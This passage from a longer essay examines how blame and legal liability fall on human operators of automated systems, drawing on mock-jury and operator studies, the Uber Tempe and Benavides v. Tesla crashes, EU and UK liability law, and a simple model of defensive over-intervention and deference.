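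Needless action is much less dangerous for the radiologist. An extra scan seldom causes an injury that a patient would notice and sue over, but a missed tumour may well cause one. Every vignette about a doctor in these experiments starts with an injured patient, so the experiments don't measure how jurors would judge an unnecessary scan that only wasted time and money. Tobia and colleagues distinguish the chance of harm from the chance of liability once harm has occurred, and their experiment measures only the latter.

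The choice that attracts the most blame therefore depends on the setting. Supervising drivers are blamed most for an override that turns a safe situation into a fatal one. Physicians choosing a drug dose are blamed most for departing from both the AI's advice and standard care. Radiologists are blamed most for dismissing a flag that proves correct, particularly after only one look. Blame in the two medical cases encourages deference to the software. But when a radiologist defers to a flag, the patient usually gets more tests, so the same decision can be both defensive deference to the software and over-treatment of the patient.

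### What operators think they answer for

Operators also judge their own responsibility. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people monitor a delivery drone through ten short videos. In each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action. An AI support system left six, four, two or one of six possible actions available and greyed out any others as unsafe. The correct action was always available in the first nine videos, but in the tenth every action led to a crash.

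Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with more. Whether the others had two, four or six actions made no difference. Participants with one action also performed best before the final crash, because they only had to accept what the system offered. Faas and colleagues see a dilemma, because the restriction that improved safety also weakened the sense of responsibility that leads many organisations to want a human overseer.

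Even participants with a single action could refuse it, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of decisions, and refusing would not have resolved the emergency. They evidently did not feel they had a real choice, though an outsider might think they did. If the manual-mode results carry over to drones, simply having a "reject" button would increase the blame on an overseer who felt she had nothing to decide. Professionals might feel more responsible than these participants, who were novices with no real drone at risk.

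Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine an ambulance that drives itself without requiring anyone on board to touch the wheel or pedals. For a crash in normal driving, 21 named the onboard crew as most responsible, 8 named the driving system or its manufacturer, and 5 named the fire department. For a crash on an emergency run, the numbers were 19, 9 and 6.

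The 18 who named the crew both times assigned it about 85 per cent of the responsibility, a large share for people who might be treating a patient in the back when the ambulance crashes. Emergency driving made the staff more anxious and less willing to ride in the vehicle, but it barely changed whom they held responsible. They may have been applying a professional rule that the crew answers for its ambulance, whoever or whatever is driving.

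One respondent would refuse to use automated driving at all if the driver could be held responsible for a crash during automated operation. This answer directly expresses a defensive motive, but it comes from only one person. The staff all worked at the same station, and Yamaguchi belongs to the city's fire bureau, so some may have given answers they thought their employer would approve of.

### From a vignette to a verdict

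Participants in these experiments know that nobody has been hurt. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that hypothetical questions mislead mainly about what people would do themselves, and less about how they judge others. Real trials also differ in that jurors hear rival experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. The German and American participants in Tacconelli's experiment were told to assume that the treatment had harmed the patient, whereas lawyers in a real case may spend days disputing this.

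A physician's rating can depend more on who is judging than on what the physician chose. German physicians rated their fictional colleague 0.67 points more favourably on average than American adults did, whereas the AI's support raised the American adults' ratings by only 0.42 points. German laypeople were the harshest of the three groups, so the physicians' leniency probably comes from their profession rather than from German culture. Court-appointed experts may judge differently from hospital physicians, however, because they have more experience of lawsuits.

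Average ratings also don't translate directly into verdicts. In the 2023 chemotherapy experiment, every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned towards finding the physician reasonable even in the least favourable version. Participants in the radiology experiments answered a question closer to the one a jury answers. With the proportions from March 2026, a jury of twelve would start with about nine members against a radiologist who had read the scan once, and about six against one who had read it twice. A majority of nine might persuade the other three jurors, while an even split could go either way.

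The direction of these effects has been more stable than their size. Awad's gap between human and machine fell from 17 points to 2.6 but did not reverse. Following the AI still helped physicians in 2023, though much less than in 2020. A lawyer could reasonably expect a supervisor's presence to shift some blame away from a manufacturer, but could not say whether it would change the outcome of a particular case.

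Tobia and colleagues note that most malpractice suits settle before a jury hears them. Each side's settlement offer depends on what it expects a jury to do. Insurers and hospitals also write policies with future lawsuits in mind. If they believe that jurors punish doctors for disagreeing with an AI, they may tell doctors to follow it, even if no jury has decided such a case.

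## How courts and statutes assign liability when automation fails

How insurers and hospitals expect a jury to rule depends on whom a victim can sue and what the victim must prove. After an accident involving an automated system, an injured person may sue the operator for negligence, the operator's employer, or the company that made the system. Occasionally the law imposes strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The state may also prosecute. These routes require different evidence, and some become much harder to pursue than others when outsiders cannot inspect the software.

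Uber's fatal crash in Tempe can illustrate every route to liability. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family, according to the lawyer Htin in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, so no court ruled on the civil claims. But investigators published enough to work out roughly how each claim would have gone under ordinary American law.

### The official account of the Tempe crash

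The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It lists three contributing failures at Uber, all of which the board traced to a poor safety culture: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate way of dealing with their complacency. The other contributing factors it lists are the decision by Herzberg, the pedestrian, to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of vehicle testing.

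The car's warning came far too late to help, but the board found that an attentive operator would probably have seen Herzberg in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This finding counts heavily against the operator, but the board also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had failed to recognise and control.

Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). Streetsblog USA reported that Uber also acknowledged underestimating how hard the operators' job was. Uber said it had switched off Volvo's automatic brakes because they were incompatible with its own system at the time.

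The NTSB says it does not assign blame, although calling one failure the "probable cause" and the others "contributing" looks like a ranking of it. Federal law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages, so a family suing Uber would have had to prove the same facts with its own evidence.

### Five routes from one crash

To win a negligence claim against the operator, the family would have to show that she owed Herzberg a duty of care, that she fell short of what a reasonable person in her job would do, and that this caused the death. None of this requires understanding the software. A camera inside the car recorded where she was looking, and her phone records showed what was streaming. But a person who monitors test cars for a living is unlikely to have millions of dollars to pay in damages.

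Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It is probably the easiest way for a victim's family to get money from a company like Uber, because the claim doesn't depend on how the software performed. But it applies only if the operator was negligent, so the family's lawyers have a strong reason to prove that she was, even if they think the company was more to blame.

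They could instead accuse Uber of negligence in its own decisions, such as cutting the crew from two to one. American courts often judge such decisions with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. Under it, a party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a second operator costs $40 an hour, and a death counts as a loss of $10 million. If cutting the second operator adds a 1 in 200,000 chance of a death per hour, the expected loss is $50 an hour and the cut is negligent. If the added chance is 1 in 400,000, the expected loss is $25 an hour and the cut is reasonable. The answer depends on a probability that only the company has the data to estimate, and it may not have tried to.

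Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in what it sold. It is a poor fit for the Tempe crash, because Uber was testing its own prototype, which it had not sold. Volvo had sold the car with a working emergency braking system, which Uber then disabled.

American courts also impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. If testing a self-driving car counted as one, the family would need to prove only that the testing caused the death, and the opacity of the software would hardly matter. But they would first have to persuade a court to classify the testing as abnormally dangerous, and courts have long treated ordinary driving as not meeting that standard.

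Only the criminal case reached a courtroom. Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, which in Arizona means causing a death through a gross failure to perceive a serious risk. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If she completed probation, the court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour. Endangerment requires recklessness, a more blameworthy state of mind than criminal negligence, but it does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. The plea therefore avoided a trial over how much Uber had contributed to the death.

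At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyers said the television show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. They argued that a crash was only a matter of time with one person in the car. Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge Uber.

Htin applies Elish and Hwang's term "liability sponge" to Vasquez, and thinks that blaming her shifted blame away from the design of the automation. This overstates the case a little, since Uber paid a settlement and Arizona's governor stopped its tests there. But the operator got a criminal record while the company lost money, and employees who hear about the case will remember the criminal record.

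Prosecutors would find it harder to convict an operator who sincerely trusted the machine if the offence required intent or knowledge. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, examines this problem for war crimes. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile system mistook a British military aircraft for an enemy missile. Its operators had about a minute to decide and lacked proper training. They trusted the system, and two airmen died. Coco asks what would have followed if the aircraft had been civilian. If the operators honestly believed the system, they might have lacked the guilty mind that the crime requires. The same belief is a weaker defence to a negligence charge, because forming it may have been careless. Legislators who create negligence offences to close this gap would also make it easier to punish operators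 for the complacency that automation tends to produce.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury has decided a product claim of a kind that could not arise from the Tempe crash. The facts come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but he was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly injured.

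McGee admitted that watching the road was his job, that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. Both sides agreed that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet. It gave no audible warning and never braked. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic brakes.

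Tesla also had ample notice that McGee misused Autopilot. In three months he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use. According to its manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but he could still use it on a two-lane country road.

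Under Florida's two tests, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Under either test, the jury has to consider what was technically possible when the company made the product. The plaintiffs proposed three alternatives: software that blocks Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera that checks whether the driver is watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

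Tesla (2025) replied in its post-trial motion that no car in 2019 had all these features, that tests showed even the most advanced cars of that year would not have avoided the crash at McGee's speed, and that McGee was the sole cause. The plaintiffs' case was weakest on causation. One of their experts conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without using Autopilot. But McGee testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle, and jurors could reasonably conclude that this belief would make a driver more willing to take his eyes off the road.

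In August 2025, the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. Marquette Law School inferred that the jury had accepted the plaintiffs' criticisms of where Autopilot could be used and how it monitored drivers. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed 33 per cent of the total, about $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss.

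McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs (Claims Journal, 2026), so his 67 per cent share of the fault reduced what Tesla had to pay without increasing what he owed. Each percentage point of fault that jurors moved from Tesla to McGee reduced the plaintiffs' compensation from Tesla by $1.29 million. A company therefore gains at the victims' expense from blaming the driver, even when the driver could never pay.

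That had been Tesla's approach in earlier cases. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Of three trials in three years, Benavides was the first in which jurors found against the company, according to the Miami Herald. It was also the first in which the victim was a bystander, who had no part in the driver's choices. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025), so it seems to have expected to win again.

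In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit and was still urging it to vacate the verdict in November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Tesla wants it thrown out entirely, citing a 2025 ruling in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on what Tesla calls materially identical evidence. Otherwise, Tesla argues, Florida law caps the award at three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million, and the Constitution limits it to the same amount as the compensatory damages. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, adds that a company that followed industry standards should not face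 punishment for an accident that was mainly the driver's fault. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the Eleventh Circuit to throw out the judgment or at least apply the cap. Even if the court removed the whole punitive award, the finding that Tesla was one-third at fault could stand.

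### Who holds the evidence

The plaintiffs needed the car's data to argue that the car had detected the danger. Tesla denied having some of that data until the plaintiffs' forensic expert found it, according to *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, an Associated Press story carried by Value the Markets. Tesla has called its late disclosure a mistake and points out that the judge found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case. It complains that their lawyers still used the episode to suggest a cover-up.

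Few injured people can afford the forensic expert and years of litigation it can take to prove that a machine failed. McGee's carelessness took no expertise to prove, because he had described it to the emergency operator minutes after the crash. Because a victim can prove the human's mistake much more quickly and cheaply than the machine's, opacity favours the manufacturer even when nobody hides anything.

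Fault is harder to prove when a machine-learning system fails. Htin contrasts these systems with a sheared bolt, from which an engineer can work out what failed and what a careful company should have foreseen. Htin expects courts to judge by the result when even the developer can't explain an output. Benavides suggests that this is not inevitable. The jury did not need to know why the software failed to brake, because the plaintiffs focused on things anyone can understand, such as letting Autopilot run on a road where the manual ruled out its use.

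### The doctor's bind

A doctor who uses diagnostic software remains responsible for the final decision because the law treats the AI as a tool, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026). A doctor who negligently follows a wrong recommendation can be sued for malpractice. But as these tools become accurate and common, using them may become part of the standard of care, and a doctor who ignores a correct recommendation could also be sued. Iong warns that this may push doctors to defer to the software defensively, a practice sometimes called "routine deferment".

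*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) collects medical evidence that gives some support to both risks. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. A patient might well question a hospital's decision not to use such a system. But in smaller studies, readers became much less accurate when the AI was wrong, and bad advice misled even doctors with training in AI.

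Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a wrong decision is not necessarily negligent. In principle, a radiologist who accepted false reassurance from the software met the ordinary standard if most competent radiologists would have done the same. This is the legal equivalent of Reason's substitution test. However, a court may decide that the whole profession relies too much on the software. Rejecting a correct recommendation also carries legal risk, because the recommendation becomes damaging evidence if the patient is harmed. Mock jurors have tended to favour doctors who followed the AI, so lawyers have some reason to advise doctors to defer to it.

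The software may also weaken doctors' ability to check it. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after they began using AI routinely. The study was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may explain the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital that introduces the software is making its doctors worse at the task for which the law will hold them responsible.

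Iong would keep the doctor primarily liable for decisions made with assistive AI, and shift liability towards hospitals and developers as systems become more autonomous. A hospital is already liable for its staff, and some scholars would give it a duty of safe care that it cannot delegate to a machine. This makes sense for a system such as the autonomous screening tool for diabetic eye disease that Sánchez describes, which gives a result without a specialist's review. In its main trial, the tool correctly identified 87.2 per cent of patients with the disease. Patients it misses have no specialist's decision to challenge, so they would have to claim against the hospital or the manufacturer.

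### What the statutes say

The European Union has chosen to help victims mainly through claims against manufacturers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Victims must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

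The new directive makes the last two easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption. Htin describes it as if complexity alone were enough to trigger it. The directive also counts a company that builds a product for its own use as a manufacturer, which might cover a developer testing its own cars, as Uber was.

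In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for negligence claims, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order disclosure, and in some cases presume a causal link, when someone sued the user or provider of an AI system for fault. The Commission has since withdrawn it. As a result, European patients get help with proof when they sue an AI system's manufacturer but not when they sue the hospital, unless national law provides it. Lawyers will probably sue the manufacturer where they can, which may take some pressure off operators.

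The AI Act, by contrast, aims to prevent harm and gives victims no right to compensation. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They do not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own safety legislation. Article 14 therefore does little for pilots and safety drivers, the operators with the longest record of being blamed.

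Britain has gone furthest in protecting the person at the wheel. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a "user-in-charge" is someone in a position to control a car who is not doing so because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. If it speeds or runs a red light, regulators deal with the company behind the feature. The immunity ends if the car asks the user to take over and the user does not do so within a set period, so its value will depend heavily on the length of that period. The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

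Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have qualified for the immunity, which covers only cars that regulators have authorised as safe without anyone monitoring the road. Both were supposed to be monitoring it. The Act therefore leaves supervisors as liable as before. That is defensible, since supervisors do have a job to do, but it leaves out the operators most likely to end up in a moral crumple zone.

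British law makes things easier for victims than for operators. Under a 2018 Act, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then claim the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The insurer, rather than the victim, then has to argue with the manufacturer about opaque software, and both companies can afford engineers.

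### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, a pioneer of the economic analysis of law, argued that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and society does not waste money on more expensive ones. Htin applies this to AI and concludes that developers should usually pay, because building in features that let people supervise a system costs a developer less than extra vigilance would cost all its users combined.

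Tesla's opponents and supporters can both use this argument. McGee could have prevented the crash simply by looking up. On that view he was the cheapest avoider by a wide margin, and the 67 per cent of fault the jury assigned him seems, if anything, too low. But liability rules affect all drivers, and it is very hard to get hundreds of thousands of people to watch a road attentively while a car does the steering, whereas Tesla could have changed the software once. Considering all drivers is the better way to decide what a company owes, because the company knows in advance that some of them will behave like McGee, and Tesla had 23 records of him doing so.

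Business groups object that manufacturers would withdraw useful systems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding several more, and that companies will respond by offering none. It also points to trade-offs in the plaintiffs' designs. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily and may be hit from behind.

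This objection has some force when a feature prevents more accidents than it contributes to. Suppose a driving aid prevents ten crashes a year and plays a part in two others. Its manufacturer may have to pay damages for the two but receives nothing for preventing the ten. If the damages exceed what buyers will pay for the extra safety, the manufacturer will drop the aid and there will be eight more crashes a year. Very large punitive awards make this more likely, particularly if companies cannot predict them.

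The Chamber's fear that liability will restrict useful systems has less force against the claim that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Such a block would have limited the system only to the roads for which Tesla's own manual said its steering function was intended. Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers gave the court the opposite prediction, that liability encourages companies to build better and safer products, though both groups' predictions suit their members.

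Htin shares some of the Chamber's worry and prefers negligence to strict liability, which he compares to a tax on innovation. He also thinks negligence suits systems that change after sale, because it can require a company to keep monitoring and updating them. But negligence brings back the problem of proof, so he proposes changing who has to prove what.

### Proving that oversight could have worked

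Many rules require a person to oversee a system whether or not anyone could do it. Htin's examples include Article 14 and a Californian proposal to require human approval before AI acts in critical infrastructure. He argues that such a rule makes a breach of duty inevitable if the task is beyond human ability. His criticism fits the Californian proposal better than Article 14, which at least requires oversight to be effective.

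Htin proposes that a company using AI should count as negligent if it puts a person in charge without designing the job around human abilities. That would include showing the operator when the system is uncertain, building in steps that force active thought, and training people on how the system fails. American rail regulators already require training on the limits of train control systems. Htin would also reverse the burden of proof for developers when a system causes harm that nobody can explain. The court would presume negligence unless the developer showed that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard.

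Moving the burden is sensible because the company has the logs, the test results and the engineers. But Htin would accept adherence to any widely recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care, and Texas already gives developers a similar safe harbour. Such rules could protect companies more than operators, since a company could document every step of a risk-management framework and still leave one bored person alone in a car at night. Tesla's main defence in Benavides was that its car met or exceeded industry standards, so the plaintiffs might have had a harder case under a rule like this.

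A requirement to show evidence of performance would be harder to satisfy with paperwork. A company could stage failures in a simulator at unannounced points in a normal shift and record how often its operators caught them. If they caught 98 out of 100, the company could fairly say that oversight worked and ask why an operator missed a real failure. If they caught only 60, a miss was to be expected, and blaming the individual would make little sense. The results would probably overstate real performance somewhat, since people in a simulator know that something is likely to happen.

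The rule would also have to specify whether the company's proof must concern an attentive operator or an ordinary one under real working conditions. Uber could have shown that an attentive person had time to react in Tempe, because the NTSB found that, but it could not have shown that people working alone stay attentive for a whole shift, because it rarely checked. If the standard is an attentive operator, nearly every system will pass and operators will continue to take the blame. If it is an ordinary operator, many arrangements that now depend on a human supervisor will fail.

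Vasquez might still have been prosecuted under the stricter version. But Uber would have had to justify relying on her alone, and it would have had a reason to gather the evidence before the crash.

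## Whether fear of blame causes too much intervention or too much deference

Operators know that they could lose their jobs or end up in court after an accident. After Arizona prosecuted the operator in the Tempe crash, a safety driver might reasonably decide to take the wheel whenever she is in doubt. An operator who expects more trouble for overruling a machine than for letting it continue might defer to it against her own judgement. Both reactions are plausible, but it is much harder to show how often each happens and whether blame causes it.

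### A model of the self-protecting operator

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how fear of blame could cause either too much intervention or too much deference. An operator can leave a system alone, which causes harm with probability p, or override it, which causes equally bad harm with probability q. For safety, she should override only if p is greater than q.

An operator who wants only to protect herself multiplies each probability by the blame she would get. If B is the blame for failing to act and C is the blame for a failed override, she overrides when p × B is greater than q × C.

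Suppose an operator's managers punish hesitation, so that her blame for harm is 10 if she left the system alone (B) and 2 if she overrode it (C). Leaving the system alone has a 2 per cent chance of causing harm (p = 0.02) and overriding it has a 5 per cent chance (q = 0.05), so she should leave it alone. But her expected blame is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 if she leaves it alone and only 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 if she overrides it. She therefore engages in defensive over-management, overriding the system even though this more than doubles the risk of harm.

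Now suppose her managers resent staff who second-guess the system, so that B is 2 and C is 10. This time p is 0.15 and q is still 0.05, so she should override. But her expected blame is 0.15 × 2 = 0.30 if she leaves the system alone and 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 if she overrides it. She therefore lets the system carry on at three times the risk, which is defensive deference.

Dividing both sides of her rule by q × B gives p/q > C/B. Under the managers who punish hesitation, she overrides once p exceeds a fifth of q. Under the managers who resent overrides, she waits until p is more than five times q. Only the ratio between the two kinds of blame matters, so doubling both would not change her choices. Blame distorts those choices only if one mistake attracts more blame than the other, as it did with the mock jurors who judged drivers and radiologists.

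Most operators care about more than blame. A safety driver, for example, could be injured in a crash. Suppose she counts her own injury as 20, whether or not she overrides. With the managers who punish hesitation, leaving the car alone scores 0.02 × 30 = 0.60 and overriding scores 0.05 × 22 = 1.10, so she rightly leaves it alone. With the managers who resent overrides, leaving it alone scores 0.15 × 22 = 3.30 and overriding scores 0.05 × 30 = 1.50, so she rightly overrides. If this is correct, blame should distort the choices of pilots and safety drivers less than those of radiologists or remote vehicle supervisors.

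The model also assumes that she knows p and q. In practice she must estimate them, and someone who expects to have to explain her decision may examine the evidence more carefully. Blame could therefore bias her threshold for acting while improving the information she acts on. Interviews and takeover records mostly provide evidence about the threshold, whereas most experiments on accountability measure how carefully people examine the evidence.

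### Safety drivers who would rather take over

*Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong et al., 2023) reports interviews with 26 safety drivers who had worked for eight Chinese companies. Twenty-one said they preferred to take control in a risky situation, even if the car's decision might be right. One of them would still insist on this after the car had been right and the driver wrong many times. If they act as they say, they intervene more than safety warrants.

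They also had good reason to fear blame. Eight said their companies would punish or dismiss them for an accident, and two-thirds thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly. One described a zero-tolerance policy, justified on the grounds that a safety driver's whole job is to prevent accidents. Another company held experienced drivers responsible for accidents caused by the new drivers they had trained. Chinese traffic law held the driver responsible even for violations caused entirely by the car. One driver said the company paid some compensation for these violations but could not restore the points taken off his licence.

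It is less clear which way this blame would push them. One driver explained that if you take over and there is an accident, you may have helped cause it, and if you don't take over, you have failed to do your job. In the model, B and C are both high for this driver, and without knowing which is higher, we cannot predict whether he will take over too much or too little.

Some of the companies wanted better test data and told drivers to be slower to take over, while others put safety first and told them to take over as soon as something felt wrong. Most drivers said they followed these instructions when nothing urgent was happening, but ignored them in an emergency and acted on instinct.

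Some of the companies took full responsibility for a crash if the car was driving itself with no human interference. This rule allows a rough test of the blame explanation, because a driver who cared only about blame would not intervene as a crash approached. The drivers told Chu and colleagues that they would take over anyway, and one would do so even if it was too late to help. Another thought that not intervening might clear him under the rule, but he did not trust the company to follow it.

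These answers suggest that changing who is liable would do little to change what drivers do in an emergency. But they are self-reports, and few people would tell an interviewer that they would let a car crash to protect their job. Chu and colleagues also suspected that some drivers were reluctant to admit neglecting their duties.

The drivers gave other reasons for taking over, including their own safety, trust in their judgement and relief at having control of the car. They usually could not tell in time what the car was about to do or why. They may have been unusually confident, because their companies had hired them for their driving and they had an average of 6.8 years of professional experience. Chu and colleagues contrast them with participants in two earlier experiments on urgent driving decisions, who tended to accept the automated system's suggestion.

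All 26 drivers worked under some threat of blame, and Chu and colleagues had no takeover records to compare with the drivers' accounts. The interviews therefore cannot separate fear of blame from fear of crashing.

### Drivers with no employer

Private owners of partially automated cars supervise them in much the same way, but have no manager to answer to. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot. Most also had FSD Beta, a version that works on city streets. Many took over often, and one doubted that FSD Beta could run for ten minutes without an intervention.

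Most of the drivers' reasons for taking over had nothing to do with blame. They expected the car to fail, disliked how it braked or steered, didn't trust it on unfamiliar roads, or enjoyed driving. Many of these takeovers were clearly prudent, since some owners described cars that steered towards other traffic or tried to run red lights. Others may have been unnecessary. One driver recalled his passenger saying after a takeover that the car would have made the turn, but that it had looked scary.

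Nordhoff and De Winter list reasons that each came up at least five times, and legal liability is not among them. They asked an open question about why people took over and did not ask specifically about liability. Its absence therefore suggests that few owners readily thought of it, but it may still have influenced them.

Informal blame does appear. One driver switched FSD Beta off as she approached a woman with a dog. She thought the car would probably not hit them but might turn badly enough to embarrass her. Another said he took over mostly for the sake of other drivers, who might think the car was about to pull out in front of them. If nobody could have thought badly of them, the first driver perhaps would not have intervened, though the second might still have done so out of courtesy.

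Among private owners, everyday disapproval may cause more needless takeovers than the law does, because an angry motorist's horn is immediate and fairly likely while a lawsuit is remote. However, the owners studied came from online fan communities and 30 per cent were engineers, so they may have been more interested in the technology's faults than in their own legal position.

### What disengagement counts can show

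California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, which are switches from automated to manual control. Khan, LeMaster and Najm analysed the 14,778 reports for 2022 and 2023 in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation. Drivers started 86 per cent of the disengagements. Khan and colleagues write that many of these were precautionary, because drivers were told to disengage if they had any doubt.

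The 86 per cent is the share of disengagements that drivers started, which does not measure over-intervention. Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous mistakes. Its software detects 10 of them and hands over control, and the driver catches the other 90. Drivers would then have started 90 per cent of the disengagements, all of them necessary. A high share may mean that the software often fails to detect its own errors.

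The reports also don't show how many takeovers were merely cautious. The department writes "some" in its summary and "many" in the body of its paper, but gives no count in either. Companies wrote their own explanations, and the 8,216 reports for 2022 contain only 238 different ones, so most must be stock phrases. Khan and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis, covering 2014 to 2018, that had to exclude about 147,000 reports because two companies had described every driver-initiated disengagement in them as "operator takeover".

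Companies also differ in which takeovers they report. Waymo leaves out those that were unnecessary according to its simulations, which are the ones a study of over-intervention needs. If 80 of 100 takeovers were unnecessary, a company that filters this way would report 20, while one that doesn't would report all 100. Apple filed 73 per cent of the reports in 2022 and 49 per cent in 2023, so the overall figures depend heavily on how one company reports.

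Even a perfect count of disengagements would not show whether fear of blame caused them. Employers who tell operators to disengage at any doubt may want to prevent crashes, avoid lawsuits, or both.

### Doctors and extra tests

Doctors don't share their patients' danger, so the model predicts that blame will influence them more than it influences drivers. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 42 psychiatrists and family doctors from one American health system about hypothetical AI tools, including one that flagged patients at risk of suicide. A family doctor wondered whether the flag would make him liable if a patient died after he had spoken to them and judged that there was no immediate danger. A psychiatrist worried about the opposite case and thought a doctor who simply trusted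 the machine would still be at fault if the patient died.

These doctors expected legal trouble whether they overruled the software or relied on it. But they had not used the tools, so Stroud and colleagues could not observe whether this worry would lead anyone to admit a patient or order a test.

A hospital that installed a screening tool could see testing increase even if no doctor thought about a lawsuit, so extra tests would not prove that doctors were protecting themselves. One family doctor said that a warning on the screen would help persuade reluctant patients to accept more testing. A psychiatrist expected false alarms from a screening tool to bring in more referrals.

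The incentive to over-test is still real. If nobody blames a radiologist for ordering a second scan (in the model's terms, C is close to zero), even a tiny reduction in his risk of being sued makes the scan worthwhile for him. But it is hard to find out how many scans this incentive explains.

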